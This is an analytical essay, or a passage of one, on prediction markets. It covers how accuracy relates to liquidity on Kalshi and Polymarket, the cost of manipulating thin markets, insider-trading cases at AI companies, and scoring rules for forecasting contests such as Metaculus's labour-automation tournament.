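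Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket were about equally accurate after Clinton and Huang controlled for question type. PredictIt remained more accurate than both, and markets with more trading were still no more accurate than those with less.

According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Kalshi objected that accuracy should mean calibration. Clinton replied that the paper's main point was inconsistent pricing, not accuracy. Prices for the same presidential outcome differed across exchanges, and their daily changes were largely unrelated. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the Harris and Trump contracts did not add up to $1. These findings are good evidence that billions of dollars did not remove obvious pricing errors, but they don't measure how far any one price was from the true probability.

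Crane and Strumpf compared exchanges on the same question over the same days, which avoids the problem of different questions. In the last month of the presidential race, PredictIt's average Brier score was 0.219, while four betting markets without its cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185. But this comparison rests on one election. PredictIt gave Trump an average chance of 53%, and Polymarket gave him 59.5%. Trump won, so Polymarket scored better. If Harris had won, PredictIt would have looked more accurate, with a score of about 0.28 against Polymarket's 0.35.

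Crane and Strumpf's comparison of Kalshi with a statistical model may be more informative, because a hard question is hard for both. In 19 Senate races with about $10 million of trading, Kalshi scored 0.090 and FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored 0.094. In 24 House districts with only $236,000 of trading, Kalshi scored 0.241 and the model scored 0.192. We would expect this pattern if a market needs a minimum amount of money to work well. But the House contracts had been open for only six days, and Crane and Strumpf warn that they can't tell whether thin trading or a bad week explains Kalshi's worse score there.

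The most popular contracts on Polymarket show how much the choice of measure matters. Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, took 679 of the largest and checked prices a week before settlement. They gave each market an attention score based on its volume, number of trades and number of traders, and labelled the top quarter high attention. The table shows how many markets were more than 25 points from the outcome:

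| | High attention | Low attention |
|---|---|---|
| Share of markets | 19 of 171 (11%) | 145 of 508 (29%) |
| Share of money | 35% | 27% |

Popular markets look much more accurate than less popular ones when each market counts equally, but less accurate when markets are weighted by the money in them. The 2024 presidential election accounts for the difference, since it made up 79% of the money in the popular markets that missed. Without it, the share of popular-market money in markets that missed would fall from 35% to about 10%. A price of 67 cents a week before a close election may have been reasonable, but it counts as a miss whoever wins.

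Forecasts on obscure questions can also look more accurate because the answers are obvious. If 100 contracts cost 2 cents each and two of them pay out, their average Brier score is about 0.02. A well-calibrated contract at 50 cents scores 0.25, but it may attract a thousand times as much trading because its outcome is so uncertain.

Several of these studies also measure volume, which is only loosely linked to the depth that sponsors pay for.

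### Why the skilled minority needs other traders

Adding traders may do little for accuracy if most of them know nothing useful. Roberto Gomez-Cram and three co-authors examined $13.76 billion of Polymarket trading from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts and 98,906 events. LeCompte (2026) explains in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the researchers compared the direction of people's trades with the results of random choices. The Jerusalem Post reports that the test used 10,000 simulations and that only 12% of the biggest winners beat them. The rest could plausibly have been lucky.

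According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, 3.14% of accounts belonged to skilled winners. On a separate set of events, 44% of them still qualified as skilled, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. Skilled accounts reacted first to news, and their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. Prices were closer to the outcome when skilled traders and market makers made up more of the trading. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram concludes that the majority of traders generate most of the volume without improving accuracy.

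An exchange that excluded the majority of traders could not expect to keep the same forecasts, because informed traders can profit only at somebody else's expense, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model. Gomez-Cram says that the majority's losses fund the informed minority, so those losses also pay for the minority's research.

Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a similar transfer in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. People buy too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly settle "no". Market makers profit from selling them these contracts, which offsets losses to informed traders and lets market makers offer smaller spreads.

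The inflation markets seem to be an exception, because they stayed accurate after most casual traders had left. According to the essay, perhaps five or ten experts kept trading against each other for a few thousand dollars a month. But casual traders' losses had already paid for the experts' models, and updating a model took only about an hour a month. At least one of the people building these models also worked for Kalshi's own trading arm, so Kalshi was in effect paying for some of the research, as a sponsor would.

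Casual bettors can also add money faster than experts can respond. A professional election trader quoted in the essay said that prices had become easier to beat as volume grew, because newcomers made worse bets and elections are too rare for many people to build good models. This is one person's impression, but it fits the finding in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that large political trades on Kalshi are associated with prices even closer to 50% than usual.

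### How much liquidity a question needs

*Minimum Viable Liquidity* proposes a formula for when a market will attract somebody who can correct its price:

liquidity needed = cost of expertise / price gap.

The cost of expertise is the smallest expected profit that would persuade an informed person to trade. It has to cover their research and the value of whatever else they could do with their time. The price gap is the difference between the current price and the true probability. If research costs $1,000 and the price is 20 cents too low, a trader would need to buy 5,000 contracts at that price to expect to break even.

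In practice the trader needs about twice as many contracts, because the price rises with each purchase. If offers are spread evenly, the first contract earns the full 20 cents and the last earns nothing, so the average is 10 cents and the trader would need to buy 10,000. The average is nearly the same in the earlier example of an automated market maker, where the expected gain of $82 on 847 contracts is about 9.7 cents each.

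The essay treats the result as a threshold above which more liquidity adds nothing to accuracy. The formula itself suggests something more gradual, because a deeper market makes it worthwhile to correct smaller errors. For research that costs $1,000:

| Contracts for sale at each 1-cent step | Smallest error worth correcting | Most that an uncorrected error adds to the expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
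| 500 | 20¢ | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 6.3¢ | 0.004 |
| 50,000 | 2¢ | 0.0004 |

The first tenfold increase in depth can improve the score by 0.036, the second by only 0.0036. This helps explain why researchers who compare busy markets with very busy ones find so little improvement in accuracy. The TradeSports contracts in Tetlock's data already had some depth, and following a baseball game takes almost no effort. Thousands of people follow US presidential elections as a hobby, so PredictIt could attract well-informed traders even though its cap would limit each trader's expected profit on a 50-cent contract mispriced by 10 cents to about $170.

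The effect of liquidity should be easier to see where trading is thin or expertise is expensive. Kalshi's House contracts may be one such case, but *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) offers better evidence. It compared order-book markets with markets run by an automated market maker using Hanson's formula, and found that the automated market maker produced more accurate forecasts, especially on questions with little activity. An automated market maker lets people trade even when no one else is trading, which matters most when there are few traders. The two systems differ in other ways too, so liquidity may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

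The Asterisk analysis also fits this pattern. It used calibration and Brier scores to measure the accuracy of Kalshi and Polymarket prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more volume were more accurate. This held on both exchanges, and for questions that Asterisk considered useful as well as those it didn't. In shorter markets, there was no statistically significant relationship between volume and accuracy.

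Asterisk suggests that the busiest short markets are on entertaining subjects and that experts take time to join a market. The wait for a payout may be another reason, because traders need a larger profit to justify it, and thin markets are less likely to offer one. But Asterisk doesn't report how large the effect was, and long markets that attract a lot of trading may differ in other ways from those that don't. The result is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that paying for liquidity makes long markets more accurate.

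### Where AI questions fall

Contracts on AI's economic effects seem likely to need a lot of liquidity. They take years to settle, and informed traders would have to understand AI systems, an occupation and the statistics used to measure it. Traders would also have few chances to reuse that work.

Prediction markets can be much more accurate when the same question comes up repeatedly. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) examined Kalshi contracts on the daily high in each city covered. The market's error was 11% lower than that of a leading public forecast, even when compared with the forecast's last update on the morning of the day in question. Someone who builds a good temperature model can use it again the next day and quickly find out whether it works.

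Suppose a forecasting model costs $50,000 to build and lasts three years. The liquidity needed to pay for it depends on how many questions it can answer:

| Use of the model | Questions in three years | Cost per question | Contracts needed to profit from a 10-cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four inflation figures, every month | 144 | $347 | 6,900 |
| Accountants, once a year | 3 | $16,667 | 333,000 |
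| 50 occupations, once a year | 150 | $333 | 6,700 |

For the accountants alone, the trader would need to buy about 333,000 contracts each year, which would cost $167,000 at 50 cents each. By June 2026, Polymarket's contract on US productivity growth had attracted only $51,000 in total trading.

A sponsor would probably do better to fund markets on 50 occupations, all with the same rules, than a market on accountants alone. The total liquidity needed is about the same, but the sponsor gets 50 forecasts instead of one. The real saving would be smaller, because each occupation needs some research of its own. Results would still arrive only once a year, nearly a year after the date they describe, so good forecasters would take a long time to improve or to show that they were not just lucky.

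More liquidity would probably do little for the accuracy of AI capability contracts such as the monthly "best AI model" ones, which settle quickly, repeat often and attract people who follow the subject anyway. It is likely to matter most in the labour contracts, where it is also most expensive to provide. A contract on a benchmark score in a year's time falls between these two, because new models provide regular news but each benchmark has its own peculiarities.

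### What an experiment would have to measure

None of these studies varied liquidity at random, so they can't separate its effect from the effect of the kinds of questions that attract it. A sponsor could separate the two by writing a large set of similar contracts and choosing by lottery which ones to subsidise. If it wanted to subsidise them all eventually, it could choose by lottery when each subsidy starts.

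Accuracy would be hard to measure. Suppose a subsidy quadruples depth and halves the typical error from 10 points to 5. The expected Brier score improves by

0.10² − 0.05² = 0.0075.

That improvement would be valuable, but luck changes the score on a single question by far more. A forecast that correctly puts an event's probability at 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the sponsor would need roughly 10,000 contracts in each group, and even more if one AI breakthrough could decide many of them together.

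Trading every question in two separate markets, one with a subsidy and one without, would remove much of the luck from the comparison. About 1,500 questions might then be enough, if the two markets made unrelated errors. But the sponsor would have to keep the two groups of traders apart. Otherwise people would buy in the cheaper market and sell in the other until the prices matched.

A subsidy might also draw researchers away from the unsubsidised contracts. That would make those forecasts worse and exaggerate the subsidy's benefit. Randomly choosing whole subjects to subsidise, such as all the contracts on office jobs, would reduce the problem but leave fewer independent comparisons.

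*What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) sets out much of what a study of liquidity and accuracy should record: spreads, depth, the prices people actually pay, forecast accuracy and who receives the gains. Results for periods when news arrives should be reported separately, because professional market makers could reduce the average spread and still leave slower traders worse off at those times. Dalen tested the method only on simulated data with many of the effects built in, so the paper offers no evidence about real markets.

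For a sponsor, the most important addition would be a record of how much research traders do. The sponsor could ask traders how long they spent on a question, and check whether subsidised prices moved earlier toward the level they reached once the information was widely known. It should also record what each contract cost to subsidise and whether any benefit lasted after the payments stopped.

The 2023 pilot, with six markets, and the later proposal for ten AI markets were both far too small to detect a realistic gain in accuracy. A trial of that size could show whether funding increases market depth and persuades a few people to do research, but a sponsor would have to rely largely on theory to conclude that more research improves forecasts.

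## Manipulation and inside information in thin markets

A deep order book helps a sponsor even if nobody does any extra research, because it makes the price harder to move on purpose. Some people want to change a forecast rather than profit from it, and the temptation is greater when others act on the forecast. A company that sells accounting software might like its customers to read that accountants' jobs are disappearing. If a training agency has promised to close its bookkeeping course when a price passes 65 cents, a rival college has a reason to push the price above that level.

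### What it costs to move a price

Take the earlier order book for the developer contract, where the displayed probability was 62%. A manipulator first buys everything for sale below 70 cents:

200 × $0.63 + 150 × $0.64 + 300 × $0.66 = $420

The highest bid is still 61 cents and the lowest ask is now 70, so the displayed probability is the midpoint, 65.5%. The manipulator then bids 64 cents for a single contract. This raises the midpoint to 67, so the forecast has risen by five points in total.

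If 62% was the correct probability, the manipulator's 650 contracts, bought for $420, are worth $403 on average, so the expected loss is only $17. With ten times the depth, the same move would take $4,200 and the expected loss would be $170.

Most real political markets are easy to move too. Hall and Paschal estimate that only 1.3% of those on Kalshi and Polymarket are expensive enough to move by 5 cents for their prices to be suitable for news organisations to report. Hall notes in Free Systems that CNN and CNBC now broadcast these prices to millions of viewers, so a small trade could attract a lot of publicity. Kalshi's contract on whether Mayor Mamdani will raise corporate taxes had less than $30,000 in total volume.

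The estimates may exaggerate the problem, because some traders have automated orders ready that don't appear in the order book. The typical spread is more than 20% of the midpoint, but for unlikely events this can be a small amount of money. A 20% spread is 10 cents on a contract priced near 50 cents, but only 1 cent on a contract near 5 cents. Still, most of these prices would be hard to move only if the estimates were very wrong.

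An automated market maker doesn't remove the problem, because the cost of moving its price depends on the subsidy. Reddy argues in *How Prediction Markets Handle Liquidity, Noise, and Manipulation* that under Hanson's formula it becomes "prohibitively expensive" to force a price to 99%. But with b, the parameter that sets the subsidy, at 1,000, a trader needs only $3,912 to move the price from 50 to 99 cents. The trader's expected loss is about $1,614 if 50% was right, which a software company could easily afford.

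### Who pushes the price back

The standard reply to concerns about manipulation is that better-informed traders can profit by trading against the manipulator. In a 2009 paper, Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea modeled a market in which a manipulator cares about the price itself and other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants. Like a gambler's trades, the manipulator's trades give informed traders more to win, so more people find it worthwhile to do research, and the price can become more accurate on average. If traders know which way a manipulator is likely to push the price, they allow for it.

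An earlier laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter supports this. They paid some traders to push the price up. The other traders adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the final prices were about as accurate as without manipulation.

But the argument requires someone watching the market with money ready. In a laboratory, the experimenter guarantees this. In the developer market, a trader who knows that 62% is right would find only one bid above 62 cents, the manipulator's offer to buy a single contract at 64. Selling that contract would earn the trader 2 cents. The trader could then offer contracts at 63 cents, which would bring the displayed price back to 62%, but would earn nothing more unless somebody bought them.

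Informed traders earn more if the manipulator defends the price. Suppose they offer 5,000 contracts at 66 cents and the manipulator buys them all. The manipulator ties up another $3,300 and loses an expected $200 to the informed traders. A $200 profit is enough to attract someone who already knows the answer, but not enough to pay for a month of research.

A long horizon makes traders less likely to correct a manipulated price. In the earlier five-year example, a trader who put the chance at 20% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere would not bet against the event until the price passed 34 cents. A manipulator could hold the price at 30 cents, and this trader would have no reason to bet against it.

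In a 2025 field experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested whether traders correct manipulated prices outside the laboratory by making random trades to shift prices in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later, and markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. People may watch real-money markets more closely, but a thinly traded contract on accountants seems more like Manifold's quiet markets than a laboratory market with alert traders. An agency that used such a contract could protect itself by acting on the average price over several weeks, because a manipulator would then have to keep the price distorted for longer.

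### What insiders add and what they cost

Inside information is a bigger problem for contracts on AI companies than for most others, because staff at a few firms often know the outcome in advance. Struct lists a Polymarket contract on whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 Flash by 15 December 2025, with 1,171 traders and $2 million in volume. Some Google employees presumably knew the planned date. A company's staff also see its models' benchmark scores before anyone else.

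The Deep View reports that some enthusiasts consider insider trading a feature because it moves prices towards the truth. If a release contract costs 40 cents and an employee who knows the launch is on Thursday buys until it costs 90, everyone who sees the price learns that a release is probably coming. Derivatives markets have also long relied on private information. An oil company may know more than other traders about its own production, and its trades help set the price of oil.

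The case against insiders follows from Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which market makers charge everyone more to cover what they lose to informed traders. Insiders therefore make research less profitable. Suppose a contract starts at 50 cents, a small number of researchers can find evidence that is right 70% of the time, and some share of traders simply know the outcome. A researcher with favourable evidence values the contract at 70 cents:

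| Share of traders who know the outcome | Lowest asking price | Researcher's expected gain per contract | Contracts needed to repay $1,000 of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50¢ | 20¢ | 5,000 |
| 10% | 55¢ | 15¢ | 6,700 |
| 20% | 60¢ | 10¢ | 10,000 |
| 30% | 65¢ | 5¢ | 20,000 |
| 40% | 70¢ | 0¢ | No number is enough |

Gamblers also lose more as the spread widens, and some will leave. The price may then be very accurate the day before a launch but poor in the preceding months, when insiders didn't yet know the date and nobody else found the market worth trading in.

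This seems a bad exchange for release dates, because the public gains only a few days' notice of an announcement the company would make anyway. Insiders could add more on questions whose answers a company might keep secret for months, such as whether it has built a system that can do most of an accountant's job, but companies also have the strongest reasons to prevent leaks of that kind.

Sponsoring a market's liquidity can make insider trading worse. More depth makes a price more expensive to manipulate, but it also lets an insider buy more contracts before the price adjusts. If a sponsor increases the depth of a release-date contract tenfold, the reward for leaking the date also rises about tenfold.

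### The documented cases

In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* in The Information. The bets are suspicious but are weak evidence of insider trading, since outsiders also follow rumours and some guess correctly. The Deep View doubted that anyone at OpenAI would risk such a valuable job for a few thousand dollars.

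At least one person apparently took that kind of risk. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee who, according to a senior executive, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report, OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or the trades, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those trades included the December bets.

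WIRED also cited an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as likely to reflect inside knowledge of OpenAI. Gizmodo reports that the positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. A search for well-timed bets will also flag some lucky outsiders, so the 60 accounts should probably be treated as suspected rather than confirmed insiders.

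The largest case involves an AI company, Google, but the bets were on its annual list of popular searches rather than on AI. In May, American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that the engineer used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer allegedly bet hundreds of thousands of dollars that well-known people such as Pope Leo XIV and Donald Trump would not be the most searched person, even when Polymarket gave them a high probability. The engineer also allegedly bet on the singer d4vd at a probability near zero.

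If the allegations are true, one trader knew that the prices were badly wrong. His trades would have given the market information it lacked, but at the expense of people who had no way to find that information and who will have less reason to trade on Google's data again. The engineer asked the court in September to dismiss the charges and denies that this was insider trading, as the title of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) indicates.

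### What the rules require

OpenAI's policy forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". In November 2026, Apple restricted its employees' and contractors' participation in prediction markets, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). A broad restriction is easier to enforce than a ban on using secrets, because the employer only has to show that someone traded, not what they knew. But it keeps out employees who understand AI well and would trade only on public information.

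US law is less settled. In February, after Kalshi had punished two traders, the CFTC's enforcement staff issued a warning, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). The CFTC relies mainly on its Rule 180.1, which bans deception in commodity trading. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes that this rule does not expressly ban insider trading. Prosecutors therefore accuse the Google engineer of misappropriating an employer's information. On that reasoning, a company that traded on its own plans might not break the rule, since the information would be its own.

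The CFTC's first insider-trading complaint over event contracts accuses an American soldier of betting on a secret military operation in Venezuela, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The soldier pleaded not guilty. In October, a Manhattan judge was still considering whether the bet counted as insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*).

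Kalshi polices its own markets. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports. For election contracts, it compares customers' names with public records of campaign staff. No similar public list exists for employees of AI companies, let alone for their contractors, suppliers and outside testers. Kalshi plans to ask some users who employs them, according to PYMNTS, but this would help only if they answer honestly. Experts told Reuters that policing the growing number of insiders could be a major challenge (Gillison and Sultan, 2026).

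Kalshi's penalties may also be too small to deter people who expect to get away with it. In one of the February cases, an editor had to give up $5,397.58 in profit and pay a further $15,000. Ignoring the two-year suspension and any damage to a career, someone facing those figures would expect to gain from cheating if the chance of being caught was below

$5,397.58 / ($5,397.58 + $15,000) = 26%.

A new CFTC rule will soon give regulators better information. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that exchanges must collect data on traders' identities and, from 29 January 2027, report trading much as futures exchanges do. The rule probably won't reach Polymarket's offshore exchange, where much of the betting on AI takes place. But Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) notes that US authorities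 consider insider trading anywhere in the world to be within their reach, and the Google engineer lived in Switzerland. On 4 December the CFTC approved another rule, on when certain kinds of event contract are against the public interest, but its announcement gave no details, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

### People who can decide the outcome

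Some insiders can change the outcome of a bet as well as know it in advance. The Gemini contract paid out only if Google released a model with exactly that name and announced it publicly. An employee who could delay the launch by a day or change the model's name could decide who won.

Benchmark contracts have the same weakness. Suppose a contract pays $1 if any model reaches 90% by the end of the year, and a company has a model that scores 91% but hasn't submitted the result. An employee responsible for submitting results could buy 50,000 "no" contracts at 70 cents, wait until January to submit, and make $15,000. That profit might well tempt the employee, even though it would be trivial to the company.

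Kalshi's rules ban trading by anyone with direct or indirect influence over the outcome, according to Crowdfund Insider's *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Issues Advisory on Prediction Markets*. In April 2026, Kalshi published disciplinary notices against three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns. The law site Mondaq expects regulators to look more closely at contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group. Reddy suggests that exchanges not list questions whose outcomes individuals can easily change, such as Polymarket's contract on whether someone would throw a sex toy onto the court at a women's basketball game. That test would rule out many release-date contracts but allow a contract on the number of accountants.

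AI companies that sponsor markets on their own products would have an unusually serious conflict of interest. They would know the likely result, control the timing, and benefit from the publicity of a high price. A company preparing to sell shares might spend $100,000 to show that traders expected its next model to lead every benchmark. No AI company appears to have done this yet.

The nearest parallel is a market that Polymarket ran on itself, in which traders bet more than $59 million on whether it would open its US exchange before the end of 2025. In November, Polymarket let in a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that made the exchange "live". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the question went to a vote recorded on a blockchain. Even if Polymarket did nothing wrong, it was hosting bets on a decision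 it controlled. An AI company could create the same kind of dispute by releasing a model to a few hundred customers just before a deadline.

A promise not to trade would only partly solve this, because the company would still control the outcome. The sponsor could fund an independent group that chooses the questions, writes the rules and oversees settlement. It could also avoid funding contracts on its own products. An AI company that funded contracts on official employment figures would have much less influence over the results, since thousands of employers decide how many accountants to hire. It might know more than other traders about what its software could do, but not about how quickly those employers would adopt it. The conflict of interest is therefore smallest for the labour contracts that most need a sponsor.

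### Secrets worth keeping

The online post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests that markets could show the public and policymakers what is happening inside AI companies, partly by drawing out what insiders know. It also acknowledges that some of this information could be dangerous to reveal. Suppose a company's AI finds a serious flaw in a popular web browser, and a contract asks whether the company will announce such a discovery by March. If employees buy the contract before engineers have fixed the flaw, attackers can infer from the rising price that the flaw exists and start looking for it.

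Other secrets are only commercial. According to the complaint against the Google engineer, early disclosure of the search rankings could have reduced advertising revenue and spoiled a coordinated launch. Outsiders may not much mind such losses, but employers will respond to leaks. The post warns that people may change their behaviour for the worse if they expect leaks. An AI company might tell fewer employees about alarming test results, leaving fewer people who could object to a release. The post also raises the question of whether markets would concentrate more wealth inside the AI companies, whose staff have better information and better tools for trading on it.

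The public would learn more from safety tests that companies were required to publish than from a market price. If a contract on whether a company will delay a model jumps from 10 to 60 cents, the price doesn't show what went wrong. A published test could show this while leaving out details that would help an attacker. A market's main advantage is that it can reveal something the company is determined to hide, but that would require employees to trade for profit on what they know, breaking their employer's rules and possibly the law.

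## Paying for forecasts without a market

A sponsor that wants to know what will happen to accountants can ask people for forecasts and pay them for their accuracy or their time, without setting up a market. Forecasters who stake nothing don't forgo interest on their money while they wait for the official figures, and nobody has to take the other side of a trade. But the payment rule then has to give forecasters a reason to report what they believe, as the chance to profit from trading does in a market, and some common rules reward people for saying things they don't believe.

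### Paying each forecaster for accuracy

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a sponsor can turn it into a payment that rewards honesty. Suppose it pays

$100 × [1 − (report − outcome)²],

with the outcome counted as 1 or 0 as before. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance that the number of software developers will fall faces these payments:

| Report | Payment if the number falls | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
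|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 70% | $91 | $51 | $79 |
| 90% | $99 | $19 | $75 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $70 |

For any belief p and report y, the expected payment is

$100 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)²].

The report affects only the last term, which costs the forecaster nothing when y equals p and something otherwise.

Under other plausible rules, forecasters can earn more by misreporting their beliefs. If the sponsor paid $1 for each percentage point put on the actual outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect to earn $58 by reporting 70% and $70 by reporting 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a similar example with a die, in which someone who knows the chance of a six is 17% scores better under a naive rule by reporting 5%. Metaculus bases its scores on a logarithmic rule, which is proper.

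The Brier payment gives forecasters a lot of money even if they do no research. Someone who knows nothing and reports 50% gets $75. Research that will move the estimate to either 70% or 30% adds only $4 on average. To make $5,000 of research worthwhile, the sponsor would have to multiply the payments by 1,250, and the person who knows nothing would then collect $93,750. The sponsor could instead pay only for improvement on a 50% forecast, but at that scale it would have to collect $30,000 from anyone who forecast 70% for an event that didn't happen. An automated market maker collects the possible loss in advance. It also pays for each improvement once, whereas a sponsor scoring 20 forecasters separately could pay for the same research 20 times.

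Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) write in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that payments like these are rare outside laboratories. Organisers usually prefer a few large prizes, which attract more publicity and are easier to administer.

### What a single prize does to honesty

Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and ten people in a contest all report 70%. The best Brier score wins the prize, with ties broken at random. An eleventh entrant who also reports 70% has a one-in-eleven chance of winning, or about 9%. Reporting 100% is a worse forecast, but it beats all the others whenever the event happens, so it wins 70% of the time, nearly eight times as often.

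The rivals can work this out too. If all ten switch to 100%, the eleventh entrant should report 99%, which wins the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen. The organiser may end up collecting guesses about what other entrants will report.

Some people do play this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize.

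Adding questions reduces the role of luck but doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show that the best forecaster can gain by reporting more moderate beliefs, however many questions there are, because a bold forecast that turns out wrong could lose them a contest they were likely to win. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better, so the distortion may often be small.

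In a model that Witkowski and colleagues cite, the simple average of contestants' forecasts is more accurate when they exaggerate than when they report honestly. But more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts are usually more accurate than a simple average, and they can make use of honest reports.

Dividing the prize money among several finishing places weakens the all-or-nothing incentive but does not remove it. An earlier Metaculus tournament on AI divided $43,500 by rank. According to its rules, entrants could expect their highest score from reporting their true beliefs. That is correct, but doing so would not necessarily maximize their expected winnings.

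Witkowski and colleagues propose awarding the prize by a lottery weighted by score. With n entrants, each one's chance of winning a single-question contest is

(1/n) × [1 + own score − average score of the others],

where the score is 1 minus the squared error. In the example, the honest entrant still has a 9.1% chance, but the one who reports 100% now has 8.3%. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do.

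This method rewards knowledge only weakly. Someone who knew the outcome for certain would win only 11% of the time, and with a $10,000 prize, going from common knowledge to certainty would add about $190 to their expected winnings. For contests with many questions, the researchers suggest holding a lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster then becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, provided the questions are independent. Questions about AI and jobs are not independent, since one breakthrough could decide many of them.

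Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used the idea, and that it needs far more questions than an ordinary contest to identify the best entrant. They propose instead scoring each entrant against the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants. If an event with a 5% chance happened, someone who had forecast 6% would score badly against the outcome but well against an average of 4% from those entrants.

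In data from a 2023 contest with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters, these scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. That would be useful for labour forecasts, since few of them settle each year. But Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that honesty is the best strategy under their rule. The rule also seems to reward private knowledge poorly, because a forecaster who knows something the other good ones don't will be far from their average even when right.

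### Metaculus's labour tournament

The main attempt to forecast AI's effect on jobs this way is Metaculus's tournament, which opened in spring 2026 with 93 questions. According to the announcement, *Labor Automation Tournament*, Metaculus will pay $10,000 of the $35,000 in prizes for accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 for accuracy on later ones. The other $5,000 is for the eight people who contributed most through their comments before September 2026, judged on their reasoning and how much they wrote.

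Anyone can enter. Metaculus also pays five "Pro Forecasters", each with at least 75 scored questions behind them, who have to explain their forecasts. Metaculus showed these forecasts on 5 December 2026, with employment measured as a change from 2025:

| Question | Median for 2030 | Median for 2035 | Middle half of the 2035 distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total US employment | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
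| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Financial specialists, including accountants | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 9.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% to 13.6% |

The ranges are probably more useful than the medians. The combined forecast gives about a one-in-four chance that software developer employment will fall by almost a third or more by 2035.

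The forecasts have become milder since the first round, described in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. In spring, forecasters expected the three occupational groups with the worst outlook to shrink by an average of 17.2% by 2035. In December, the equivalent figure was 9.6%. Forecast unemployment among new graduates in 2035 fell from 12% to 10.5%. The published figure is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the change could reflect people changing their minds or different people joining.

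Metaculus asked forecasters how total employment would change by 2035 if AI benchmarks stagnated. The median forecast was a 0.7% rise, about three percentage points above the unconditional forecast. Forecasters therefore seem to associate further AI progress with lower employment, though 48 people answered the conditional question and 61 answered the unconditional one, and the two groups may differ.

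Each question drew between 25 and 63 forecasters, with a median of 38. The accuracy prizes come to about $320 a question, or roughly $8 per forecaster on a typical one. The largest part of the prize money, $20,000, won't be paid until 2036, and at 4% interest it is worth only about $13,500 today. Empiricrafting describes Metaculus's contests as having few participants and small financial incentives. A Metaculus employee replied in the comments by pointing to the prizes and the paid professionals. Still, few people would spend a week researching a question about accountants for a share of $320.

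Yet wherever Metaculus asked about both 2030 and 2035, more people made forecasts for 2035. The larger prize may explain some of this, but forecasters also didn't have to lock up money for nine years, as they would in most markets.

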